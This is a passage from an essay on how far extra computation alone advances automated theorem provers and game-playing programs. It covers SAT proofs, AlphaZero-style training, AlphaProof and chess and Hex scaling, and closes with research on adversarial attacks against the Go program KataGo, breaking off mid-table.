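General-purpose provers haven't matched EQP, which looks like the strongest evidence against this reply, but they were probably tested with far less computation than EQP used. In June 2023 the Robbins problem still had the TPTP library's highest difficulty rating, 1.00, which means that only a specialised program had solved it. The library stops each run after 300 seconds. If a processor core in its test machines executes about 3 billion instructions per second, that limit allows about a fortieth of the instructions that EQP used. The rating therefore shows that general provers hadn't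 become forty times as efficient as EQP on this problem, but not whether one of them could solve it in a week.

Ganesalingam and Gowers prefer to copy human methods, but in *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (2013) they wrote that the Robbins proof suggests that the advantages of machine-oriented search outweigh those of their own approach, and they wondered whether theorem proving might turn out like chess. They added that one should expect this for the Robbins problem and similar problems.

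More problems of that kind came from the Equational Theories Project, a collaboration that worked out which of several thousand simple algebraic laws imply which others. More than 8 million of these implications are true. In *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project*, Janota (2025) found that the prover Vampire could prove all the true implications he considered and refute the vast majority of the false ones. *ATPs usage*, a draft guide by the project's contributors to the provers they used, first advises trying several settings and allowing enough time and memory. Some proofs that a prover missed within one second turned up within eight, with nothing else changed, and others took hours.

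Prover9 first found one of the slow proofs after several hours, with settings that deliberately allowed a large search. Better settings cut the time to 0.2 seconds, a speedup of tens of thousands of times, but nobody had those settings until the slow search had succeeded. Vampire's developers, after several attempts and with the Prover9 settings as a model, got their program to find the proof in 3 seconds. According to the guide, once some configuration finds a proof, the user can usually adjust the configuration to get a short proof quickly. So computation can find the first proof of a theorem before anyone understands how to search for it efficiently.

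### Cube-and-conquer

The largest computer searches for proofs use SAT solvers. In the 1980s Ronald Graham conjectured that, however many colours are used to colour the whole numbers, some Pythagorean triple will be all one colour. He offered $100 for the two-colour case, which Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled with a SAT solver in 2016. They found that two colours can avoid such a triple for the numbers up to 7,824 but no further. Dean and Naibo report that the computation took over four years of processor time on a machine with 800 cores. That is about two days if every core was busy.

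Their method, cube-and-conquer, has four stages.

1. The researchers write the question as a formula. Each number gets a variable, true for red and false for blue. The triple 3, 4, 5 contributes two clauses, one requiring at least one red number and the other at least one blue. After some simplification, the formula for 7,825 has 3,745 variables.
2. A "look-ahead" solver splits the formula into cases. It tries both values of a variable, measures how much the rest of the formula simplifies each time, and splits on a variable that simplifies both halves a lot. It does the same within each half until the remaining formulas look easy. The list of choices that leads to one of these formulas is a cube.
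3. A clause-learning solver works on each cube. The cubes don't depend on one another, so hundreds of cores can work at the same time.
4. If every cube ends in a contradiction and the cubes cover all cases, no colouring exists. The solvers record their reasoning, and a separate program checks the record, which for the Pythagorean triples is the 200-terabyte proof.

Splitting the problem into cases reduces the total work, just as six well-chosen cases replaced 512 colourings of the numbers 1 to 9, while the 800 cores only divide up the work that remains.

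Heule then used the same method to settle a much older question. Issai Schur's problem asks for the largest n such that the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured, using a given number of colours, without any sum a + b = c having a, b and c all the same colour. A computer search in the 1960s found that the limit for four colours is 44. In 2017 Heule showed that the limit for five is 160, with a two-petabyte proof ten times the size of his earlier proof.

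Keller's conjecture needed much less computation. The conjecture is that if equal cubes fill space without gaps or overlaps, two of them must share a complete face. Mathematicians had proved this for up to six dimensions and refuted it for eight or more. Joshua Brakensiek, Heule and two colleagues proved the remaining case, dimension seven, in 2019. About 40 computers took half an hour, and the proof is about 200 gigabytes, a thousandth of the size of the Pythagorean triples proof. The run was short because earlier mathematicians had turned a question about infinite space into one about finite graphs, and the team had found symmetries that removed most of the cases.

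Human preparation matters in the other large SAT proofs too. Heule, Kullmann and Marek tuned the rule for choosing splits to suit the Pythagorean formula. Dean and Naibo note that two later results, one on colouring an infinite square grid and one on finding empty hexagons among scattered points, needed more sophisticated encodings, which people had to devise. SAT solvers had also improved so much since Graham posed his question that a 1980s program could not have produced the 2016 proof, even on the 2016 machine.

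The method also can't settle every kind of question, because each formula covers only one finite case. If every range of numbers could have been coloured without a single-coloured triple, the team could have tried larger and larger ranges forever without learning that. Graham's full conjecture is about any number of colours, so a program that settles one number of colours at a time can never prove all of it.

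The reply is that once the method existed, the open cases differed from the closed ones only in scale. This fairly describes Schur's problem, where the fourth and fifth cases pose the same problem with different numbers of colours. Getting from the fourth to the fifth took about half a century. To prove the answer for four colours, a search has to rule out all of the roughly 10^27 colourings of the numbers from 1 to 45. For five colours, it has to rule out more than 10^112. For six, mathematicians already know valid colourings of the numbers up to 536, so a search would face more than 10^417. Splitting the problem cleverly makes the search enormously smaller, but each new case is so much larger than the last that solving one doesn't make the next feasible.

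### The threshold argument

The best reason to expect many problems to be solved at once is the threshold argument, that steady gains look like a leap when many valued problems are similarly difficult. Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape and computing power as water rising slowly over it, with arithmetic in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and skills such as locomotion on the peaks. He used the image to argue that machines would eventually reach everything, but it also illustrates the threshold argument. When the water rises by a metre, it covers only a narrow strip of a steep slope but can flood a whole plain.

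If each step of a proof offers b choices, finding a proof of d steps means searching about b^d candidates, so a problem's difficulty, measured in powers of ten, is d × log₁₀ b. Suppose the proof lengths of 1,000 problems follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five steps. The prover starts with a tenth of the computation that the median problem needs, and its computation then increases a hundredfold.

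| Effective branching factor | Problems solved before | Problems solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 421 | 579 |
| 2.5 | 308 | 692 |
| 1.6 | 164 | 836 |
| 1.25 | 20 | 980 |

The proofs have the same spread of lengths in every row. With a factor of 10, five extra steps take 100,000 times as much computation, so the problems need very different amounts, and a hundredfold increase solves only 158 more of them. With a factor of 1.25, five extra steps take only three times as much. Nearly all the problems then need similar amounts of computation, so the prover goes from solving almost none to solving almost all. Good guidance reduces the computation that problems need and also narrows the differences between them. A leap from inference compute is therefore most likely for a prover that already has good guidance, and least likely for the blind search that Lighthill had in mind.

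The argument works only if the problems people care about require similar amounts of computation and affordable computing budgets are about to grow past those amounts. The prover must also keep finding harder proofs as its budget grows, without first running out of memory or discarding the proof through an incomplete heuristic like EQP's.

Open problems may cluster in difficulty, because mathematicians work on questions slightly beyond their present methods. Many famous problems are therefore probably about equally hard for people, but it is much less clear that they are equally hard for a machine. *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* quotes the computer scientist Manfred Kerber, who found it disappointing to watch a prover search blindly and fail on a problem that seems trivial to people, although provers of the same kind had helped to settle the Robbins problem. If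 difficulty for people and difficulty for provers differ that much, problems that look equally hard to a mathematician could require amounts of computation that differ by many powers of ten.

The evidence from classical provers is mixed. Problems in the Equational Theories Project are extremely bunched in difficulty. Vampire proves 99.97 per cent of the 8 million true implications within a small fixed budget, and only about 2,400 need more. But these are short statements about a single operation, and few would interest anyone individually. The TPTP library is far more varied, and there the rough extrapolation from the 1990s gave only 20 to 70 more problems, out of 314, for a thousandfold increase in time, as one would expect if the problems vary widely in difficulty. Longer runs of those provers are therefore unlikely to produce a leap, but the table shows that difficulty in the same library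 could be distributed quite differently for a prover with better guidance.

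## The case that the ceiling belongs to the guidance

People who hold a third position accept the evidence for a plateau but dispute its cause. They think a search with fixed guidance levels off because the guidance ranks the remaining proofs too low for the search to reach them, and that using computation to improve the guidance raises the plateau. According to the threshold argument, a leap is most likely for a prover that already picks its steps well. Supporters of the third position think a developer can get such a prover without any new insight into mathematics, by training the guidance on data from the search itself.

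### What a better guess at each step is worth

Suppose a proof needs 40 correct steps, and the prover gets no feedback until it has written a complete attempt. If each step has a 50 per cent chance of being correct, about one attempt in 10^12 succeeds. At 90 per cent per step, about one in 68 does. The table gives the average number of attempts needed for proofs of three lengths.

| Chance of a correct step | 20 steps | 40 steps | 80 steps |
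|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 million | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 70% | 1,250 | 1.6 million | 2.5 × 10^12 |
| 90% | 8 | 68 | 4,600 |
| 99% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

If a prover picks the right step 50 per cent of the time, a developer who can run a thousand tries per problem would need a billion times as many to find a 40-step proof. No practical increase in sampling would close that gap, but a modest improvement in guidance would. A prover that picks the right step with probability p has an effective branching factor of 1/p, so raising p from 50 to 90 per cent cuts that factor from 2 to 1.11.

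The example assumes that each step is equally hard, that only one route leads to the proof, and that the prover gets no feedback along the way. The last assumption matters most, as it did in Gowers's argument about repeated large searches. Lean flags steps that break its rules, but a legal step can still bring the prover no closer to a proof. Guidance is therefore needed both to propose steps and to judge whether the resulting position is promising.

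### The loop in AlphaGo Zero

The best-known way to turn computation into guidance comes from AlphaGo Zero, the Go program described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Earlier versions of AlphaGo learned first from human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with completely random play and learned by playing against itself (Google DeepMind, 2017). Each round of training has four stages.

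1. The network proposes. It gives each legal move in the current position a probability.
2. The search tests the proposals. It follows 1,600 lines of play from the position, favouring moves that the network likes, moves that have turned out well so far and moves it has rarely tried. At the end of each line the network estimates who is winning, and the search uses the estimate to update its view of the moves that led there.
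3. The program plays a move, usually one that the search visited often, and carries on until the game ends.
4. The network learns. It adjusts its probabilities towards the search's visit counts and its estimates towards the actual results. The next round starts with the adjusted network.

Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 40 per cent and another 10 per cent, and the search finds that the first loses a group of stones five moves later. The search then visits the second move far more often. After training on many such corrections, the network gives the second kind of move a higher probability before any search, and the next search can spend its 1,600 lines on what follows that move. The loop keeps improving only as long as the search's choices are better than the network's first guesses, because otherwise the network would be training on choices no better than its own.

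At the end of training, AlphaGo Zero was still far stronger with search than without it. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network alone played the move it rated most probable. That gap implies odds of about 200,000 to one, too long to measure directly. Yet the network alone was almost as strong as the AlphaGo program that had beaten a professional player in 2015, which was rated 3,144 with search. Training had given the network much of the benefit of earlier searches, so that it could choose strong moves from a single evaluation of the board.

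The same loop, in a program called AlphaZero, then learned chess and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) contrasts AlphaZero with earlier chess programs, which took a lot of human effort to adapt to any other problem. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program, which examined about 70 million. Critics objected to the match's time controls and to Stockfish's small memory, but neither objection explains why Stockfish lost while examining nearly 900 times as many positions a second.

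In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero players of many sizes on two small games, Connect Four and Pentago, to measure how much they improved with more training. In both games, ten times the training compute added about 220 Elo points if the network was the right size for that amount of compute, and the trend held until the players were close to perfect. Andy Jones had found a similar trend in Hex. Nearly all of the training compute went to self-play, which used about 2,000 evaluations of the network for each one used to train it. So "training compute" in this loop is mostly search done in advance, with the results stored in the network.

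Noam Brown, who helped build the poker program Libratus, said in a 2024 TED talk that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds about a hand helped it as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times as long. People often cite this as evidence for inference compute, and it is good evidence that a program should do some search, because no developer could have afforded the larger model. But it compares searching with not searching, so we can't infer from it how much the program would gain from thinking for 20,000 seconds instead of 20. The "100,000 times" must also be a projection from smaller models, since nobody trained the large one.

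### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies the loop to theorem proving. Thomas Hubert, Rishi Mehta and their colleagues described its method in *Nature* in November 2025. AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It takes the statements still to be proved in Lean and outputs a tactic, which is a command such as "use induction on n", along with an estimate of how much of the proof remains.

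The tree search needed some changes because a proof isn't a game. An ordinary node in the tree needs only one successful continuation, but a tactic like induction replaces one goal with several, and the prover has to prove all of them. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls such a point an AND node. A Go position also has at most 361 legal moves, while a prover can write endlessly many tactics, so the search has to keep sampling new ones from the network at the places that look most promising. Kripner and Straka (2026), who rebuilt this type of prover from open data, describe both features in *NanoProof*. Their version rewards a proof according to the depth of its tree, which encourages the program to split a problem into parts that it can solve separately.

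The harder problem was finding statements to practise on. A Go program can always play another game against itself, but a prover needs statements to prove, and people have written few of them in Lean. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the company trained one of its Gemini language models to translate about a million ordinary maths problems into Lean. One problem can have many translations, and the summary from Nature Asia (2025) puts the number of formal statements at 80 million. AlphaProof can still learn from a mistranslation by proving or disproving the statement as written. A scheduler gives more attempts to statements at the edge of the prover's ability than to those the prover always proves or has never proved. According to Kripner and Straka, the translation took more computation than the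 reinforcement learning, at about 100,000 TPU-days compared with 80,000. (A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.)

AlphaProof also trains while it is trying to solve its hardest problems. It generates variations of the target problem, tries to prove them, trains on the proofs it finds and returns to the target with the updated network. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof repeated this process until it had a full solution. It solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. One problem took minutes and the others up to three days, whereas the contestants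 had two sessions of four and a half hours.

Plain search helps AlphaProof much less. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind and academic mathematicians, tests a slightly improved AlphaProof without training its network during the test. On 100 statements with known solutions, AlphaProof proved 43.1 per cent with 1,000 search steps per problem and 48.7 per cent with 16,000, a gain of 1.4 percentage points for each doubling. At that rate, it would need about 5,000 times more search to reach the roughly 66 per cent that the best systems in the comparison proved, and there is no reason to expect the rate to hold that far.

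AlphaProof is no longer close to the frontier. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), from ByteDance, reports that AlphaProof solved 56 per cent of PutnamBench, a set of university contest problems, at about 500 TPU-days per problem, while ByteDance's prover solved 88 per cent with less computation. General language models have since gone further. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran such models without tree search, in a simple loop where the model edits a Lean file, reads the errors, writes notes on what failed and tries again. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open model, matched AlphaProof's 50 solutions on the *Formal Conjectures* set with spending capped at less than 30 cents a problem. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78 problems in that set and all six problems of the 2026 Olympiad. On open conjectures about number sequences, *OEIS Open* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30 per cent, against 9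 per cent for AlphaProof Nexus, a successor that uses AlphaProof for parts of a proof.

These results support the third position in general, but not AlphaZero's loop in particular. Moalla and colleagues kept their own loop unchanged and swapped the model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the loop needed a cap of $25 per problem to solve 66 of the 100 statements. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it needed less than $9 to solve as many. On FATE-X, a set of algebra problems at the level of PhD exams or beyond, the newer model solved 90 at $38 a problem, while the older one had solved 81 at $113. Better guidance raised the number solved even though spending per problem fell by about two-thirds. But general models get most of their guidance from text and from other kinds of training, so an AlphaZero-style search of Lean proofs is only one way to get it, and so far not the best. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question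 whether small models with tree search could compete at equal compute.

### Longer search and more training in one prover

AlphaProof and its rivals differ in many ways, so comparing them makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one difference. In *REAP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test on a small prover of AlphaProof's type, with 1.7 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate existing Lean proofs, then ran the loop on about 25,000 contest problems. They evaluated it mainly on miniF2F, a set of 244 school and Olympiad problems, with 32 attempts at each.

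| Network | Search steps per attempt | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 8,192 | 152 |
| After the loop | 512 | 188 |
| After the loop | 2,048 | 194 |
| After the loop | 4,096 | 194 |
| After the loop | 8,192 | 195 |

With sixteen times as much search, the finished prover solved seven more problems. The training loop added 43 at the same search budget, and even with a sixteenth of the search, the trained network solved 36 more problems than the untrained one did with the full budget. The loop used 60 GPU-days, about as much computation as fifteen runs of the whole test at the largest budget, but a developer has to run it only once.

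The strongest provers solve over 99 per cent of miniF2F, so this prover's plateau at 194 or 195 problems isn't due to a shortage of provable ones. A search with better guidance could have solved nearly all of the other 49, but this prover's extra search didn't. This directly supports the claim that the ceiling belongs to the guidance, although the evidence comes from a single small model.

Wang and colleagues also found that, on the 151 problems the prover could solve both before and after, the average search tree shrank from 2,368 positions to 119, and the average proof from 21.7 steps to 5.2. Part of this reduction arose because the loop counted every step equally, whatever it contained, and the prover learned to pack several operations into one. Lean took 3.6 times as long to check a typical step at the end as at the start. Allowing for that, the reduction in work is perhaps fivefold rather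 than twentyfold.

### Whether training extends a prover's reach

The main objection is that a model that learns from its own successes may only get better at what it could already do. Training would then make it faster, but the set of problems it can solve with enough attempts would stay the same or shrink.

Yang Yue and colleagues made this case in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual reasoning, using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as k grew into the tens and hundreds. The original models also already assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that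 the training had made good answers more frequent but had narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Learning from a stronger model's solutions widened that range.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that the usual training runs are too short and too narrow. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on a broad mixture of tasks, and it learned to solve some puzzles that the original model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some maths tests where it was already good, pass@k at large k stayed flat or fell, as Yue and colleagues would predict, so both results can be right for different tasks.

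For long proofs, the distinction between sharpening and extending matters less than it seems. Suppose a prover's chance of guessing each step correctly rises from 50 to 90 per cent. It could already have guessed every step of a 40-step proof, but the number of attempts needed to find the whole proof falls from about a trillion to about 68, on average. A forecaster should call that an extension of its reach. Sharpening reduces reach only when the model settles on one approach and stops trying others that some problems need.

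The results in *REAP* show little sign of that loss. The untrained network solved 152 problems, and 151 of these were also solved by both later versions that Wang and colleagues compared with it, so the loop lost at most one problem while gaining 43 or more. This looks better than what Yue and colleagues found, probably for two reasons. The prover started out much weaker, as in Nvidia's puzzles. It also learned from proofs found by tree search, which reaches proofs that the network alone would almost never write out in full. An untrained network might still catch up with a thousand times more search, but the loop would then have matched the effect of a thousandfold increase in inference compute.

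A stricter limit is that a prover can't learn from a problem it never solves. ByteDance's team removed from its training set every problem that the starting model couldn't prove under any prompt. The prover could still improve because steps learned on easier problems carry over to harder ones. If it guesses each step correctly half the time, it needs about a thousand attempts to find a ten-step proof, and practising on proofs of that length can improve the guesses it will need for a 40-step proof. AlphaProof's scheduler and its variations on the target problem also help the prover learn from problems within its reach.

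It is less clear how well this holds for harder problems. ByteDance's previous system solved 35 of the 100 graduate-level problems in FATE-H and 9 in the harder FATE-X. The newly trained prover by itself solved 57 and 10. The full system, which added one model that writes proofs in ordinary language and another that breaks those proofs into lemmas, solved 33 on FATE-X. Most of the improvement on FATE-X therefore came with a change of method.

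### Whether this is still compute alone

If "compute alone" means an unchanged prover, the loop doesn't qualify, because it changes the network. But AlphaProof's work at the Olympiad makes that definition seem artificial, because nobody at Google DeepMind supplied an idea between giving it a problem and receiving the proof. Like inference compute, AlphaProof's computation was used on a single problem, for up to three days, but part of it updated the network.

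The loop does count as computation alone on the widest reading, which holds only the design, the data and the learning procedure fixed. AlphaZero is the clearest case, since the rules of the game were its only data and the same procedure worked for Go, chess and shogi. AlphaProof fits less well because it depended on a million problems that people had written. More computation can produce variations on those problems, but it doesn't supply more human-written ones.

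A fixed training recipe can also create its own ceiling. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained the same kind of player on checkers and on Oware, an African board game. Larger networks played better up to a certain size, then worse. Oware players trained with different settings became stronger, so the earlier ones had not reached perfect play. Neumann and Gros explain that these games lead to a fairly small set of endings, which therefore appear very often in the training data. The largest networks got better at those endings and worse at the openings, which matter more. A prover that practises on whatever it can already solve might go wrong in a similar way, by perfecting its handling of routine goals.

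Wang and colleagues doubled their prover's search budget at every stage of training. Its success rate on the training problems rose from 19 to 45 per cent over four stages, but progress had begun to level off by the third. They then changed the training method so that the prover trained on small batches of problems, made eight attempts at each and, later on, learned only from selected proofs. Its miniF2F score rose from 191 problems to 195. The search budget had doubled automatically, but people had to notice the slowdown and decide what to try next.

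## How playing strength grows with computation in chess, Go and Hex

The small prover in *REAP* solved only seven more problems with sixteen times as much search, but that result covers one program over a narrow range. Programmers have run similar tests on game programs since the 1970s, often varying the computation by a factor of a thousand or more.

### Belle, one ply at a time

In 1977 Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories developed Belle, a computer built only to play chess. According to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, special circuits for generating moves and scoring positions let it examine 160,000 positions a second by 1980.

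Thompson tested how much a deeper search helped Belle by matching it against a copy of itself that searched one ply deeper (a ply is one move by one player). When Belle searched three plies and the copy four, Belle scored 4 points out of 20. With four plies against five, it scored 5.5. Those scores correspond to Elo gaps of about 240 and 170 points. In a larger experiment, he played every depth from four to nine plies against every other, again with twenty games per match.

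Monroe Newborn had suggested that doubling a program's speed adds 100 rating points. If each extra ply takes 5.5 times as much work, that comes to about 250 points per ply. Belle gained roughly this much per ply up to a rating of about 2,000, and less after that. Thompson left the conclusions to his readers. He later recalled a curve that was going to level off, but he had measured only its steep part and couldn't tell where it would start to flatten.

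Belle gained less from each additional ply, which ordinary logarithmic growth doesn't explain. Each ply multiplies the work, so logarithmic growth would give the same gain every time. A commenter on *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 post by Hippke, suspects that Thompson mistook such growth for a plateau, which is a common mistake but doesn't fit this result. The small number of games is a better objection. When Arsenault and Heinz (1999) discussed such experiments in a newsgroup, Arsenault said he didn't know how many games each depth would need for a statistically significant result. Twenty is certainly too few, since a score of 4 out of 20 is compatible with a true gap between about 60 and 420 rating points.

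### Stockfish 8 with less and less time

Hippke tested a much stronger program over a much wider range of thinking times. He played Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program from 2016, against a copy with half the thinking time. He kept halving the time, twelve times in all, going from 17.5 million positions per move to about 4,300. The first halving lowered the program's rating by 14 Elo points and the last lowered it by 335.

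The individual steps are noisy: one halving lowered the rating by 175 points and the next by only 86. The match behind the figure of 14 had 100 games, so its margin of error would be about 35 points either way even if three quarters of the games were draws. Hippke raised the number of games to 1,000 for the second half of the ladder. Adding several steps together smooths out much of the noise and allows a comparison with Houdini 3, a rival program that a tester named Laskos put through a similar ladder in 2013.

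| Increase in positions per move | Elo gained by Stockfish 8 | Elo gained by Houdini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 to 65,000 (16 times) | 899 | 904 |
| About 65,000 to 1 million (16 times) | 403 | 541 |
| About 1 million to 4 million (4 times) | 63 | 172 |
| About 4 million to 17 million (4 times) | 34 | Not tested |

Houdini 3 and Stockfish both gained strength more slowly than logarithmically as search increased. Their gains were almost identical at first, but Houdini's lasted longer. Hippke estimates that a doubling starts to add less than 70 points at about 4 million positions per move for Houdini and 1 million for Stockfish. So there is no single amount of search at which chess programs stop improving. Nobody in the discussion under his post was sure why these two differ.

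Part of the flattening comes from chess itself. Play cannot get better than perfect, and good players often draw with each other, so the stronger side finds it harder to pull ahead as both improve. In the Houdini matches, the share of draws rose from 16 per cent with the shortest searches to 61 per cent with the longest. Laskos extrapolated from his results that a perfect player would be about 1,700 points above Houdini 3 at its normal strength. This figure is a guess, but it suggests that Houdini was still some way from perfect play.

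Hippke also estimated how slow a computer could be and still match Garry Kasparov, whose rating was about 2,850. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), he concluded that Stockfish 8 could have done so on a 100 MHz 486, a home-computer processor from 1994. He later used benchmarks of Stockfish on real old machines to revise the date to 1997, but he warns that his speeds for such early years could be wrong by a factor of a few. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) repeats the 1994 estimate, although Hippke had already revised it.

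On the ladder, Stockfish reaches a rating of 2,850 by examining about 80,000 positions per move. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, so it examined that many in less than a thousandth of a second. Ratings from computer matches don't translate exactly into human ones, but the gap is large enough to allow for a lot of error in the conversion. Stockfish needs so few positions because it is much better at choosing which ones to examine and at judging them.

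### Hex on boards of different sizes

We can't use chess to study how computing needs grow with the difficulty of the problem, because chess has only one board size. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, chose Hex for this reason. Two players take turns placing stones on a rhombic board, and each tries to connect one pair of opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero's method, in which a network learns from games it plays against itself using search. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against one another. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, so he set perfect play at zero Elo and gave weaker players negative ratings.

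On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training compute is near random play when compute is low, then rises steadily, and levels off only because perfect play cannot be improved. In the rising part, ten times the training compute adds about 500 Elo points, more than double what Neumann and Gros found for Connect Four and Pentago.

In Hex, each step up in board size multiplies the training compute needed for perfect play by seven. The game itself grows much faster. A 9×9 board has 17 more cells than an 8×8 board, and so about 129 million times as many arrangements of black stones, white stones and empty cells. A trained network avoids nearly all of that growth, but its compute still grows exponentially. If the sevenfold increase continued up to a 19×19 board, perfect play would take about 280 million times as much training compute as on 9×9. Jones found that curves fitted to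 the smaller boards predicted the larger ones well, but he could not check beyond 9×9 because MoHex does not play perfectly on larger boards.

Jones found no "spikes" in performance as compute or board size grew. A spike as compute grew might have meant that "the model had achieved some key insight", but ratings changed smoothly with both compute and board size. He allows that this could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. The checkers and Oware networks that got worse as they grew are exceptions to smooth progress, but they are not examples of a leap in strength.

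Jones found that a Hex player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of its games. He noticed that a simple lottery gives similar results. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two thirds of the time. Jones suggests that each Hex player may in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that the one with the better strategy wins.

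The lottery matches Jones's measurements only approximately. In the lottery, a player with n draws beats one with m draws with probability n/(n + m), which is exactly the Elo formula with 400 points for each tenfold increase in draws. Jones measured 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and about 600 when he rated every network against a single strong opponent. At 500 points, a player with twice the compute wins 70 per cent of games. Jones says that, on this evidence, the resemblance could be luck. Still, the lottery shows that more draws from the same pool can produce steady progress without a steady supply of insights.

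### Smooth ratings and sudden victories

The best chess programs have also improved smoothly over time. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the rating of the top program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list between 1984 and 2018, and found no jump worth ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The biggest jump, in 2008, was worth four years. That year a much stronger program, Rybka 3, reached the top of the list just as the association moved some programs to faster computers, and both changes contributed. Since the list mixes new programs with new machines, it can't isolate the effect of computation, but evidently neither produced a leap.

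Yet many people remember a leap, because a machine that had always lost to the world champion started to win. The best program on the Swedish list rose from 1,631 points in 1984 to beyond the best human players by about 2005, a gain of roughly 55 to 60 points a year. At that rate, a program takes about seven years to go from scoring 24 per cent against a fixed opponent to scoring 76 per cent. The threshold argument applies here with a single threshold, beating the champion, so seven years of steady progress look like one event if the public follows only those matches.

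### One network with longer and longer searches

Jones's 500 points come from more training, with search fixed at 64 positions per move. He also varied the search of fully trained 9×9 networks from 1 position to 512, the closest equivalent to running a fixed prover for longer. Each network's rating followed an S-shaped curve. The first increases in search helped a lot, and later ones less and less.

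Perfect play can't fully explain the plateau, because networks that were still far from perfect also levelled off. Their plateau is a practical limit, since a search that never permanently discards a move would eventually find perfect play.

Within the range Jones tested, ten times more training compute allowed about fifteen times less search at the same playing strength, down to a search of a single position. He had expected that improving play through search would take much less compute than improving it through training. He explains that search has to improve only the current move, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

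*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) reports a wider test. Braun trained a network of 6.3 million parameters from scratch and tested it with up to 100,000 searches per move. The final training run cost $43 in rental fees. He also trained a network less than one-thirteenth the size on positions from the larger network's games.

| Searches per move | Elo of the full network | Elo of the small network |
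|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | Not reported |
| 100 | 2,456 | Not reported |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | Not reported |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 2,697 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 2,873 |

The first 100 searches added about 800 points to the full network's strength, and the last tenfold increase added 137. Each figure has a margin of about 50 points. The longest searches explored up to 16 lines in parallel, which can make them slightly less efficient, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop in gains.

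With 100,000 searches, the small network was about as strong as the full one with 1,000. If the computation per search is proportional to the size of the network, the small one used about seven times as much computation to reach that strength. With a fixed amount of computation per move, it would be much better here to use the larger network than to run more searches with the smaller one.

Continuing Braun's training run also hardly changed the network's strength, and he expects more of the same training to add only tens of points. Stockfish 13 at strong settings is about 400 points better. To close that gap, he would try a larger network, more search during the practice games, more new games per training step, or keeping old games in the training data longer. Most of these changes would use more training compute, but someone has to choose among them.

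### Blind spots in Go

Average ratings can hide specific weaknesses, and research on Go shows how poorly extra search can correct them. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, learns much as AlphaGo Zero did and plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat it. Their attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo.

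The attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's small groups. In Go, a group is captured when the opponent occupies every empty point next to it, and the attacker surrounds the ring until it can capture it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent. It often detects the danger only one move before the capture, too late to prevent it. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90 per cent of games without a computer's help.

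Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo much more time to search. With 4,096 searches per move, already enough to make it superhuman, it lost 97 per cent of its games against the attacker. With a million it lost 82 per cent, and with ten million, 72 per cent. Ten million searches take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but with more training it found variations that worked. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other repairs. The first was to train attacker and defender in turn against each other for nine rounds. The second was to replace KataGo's type of network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods,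 with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Each row of the table shows one defender's results against an attacker trained to beat it.

| Defender | Attacker's wins at 4,096 searches | Attacker's wins with longer searches |
|---|---|---|
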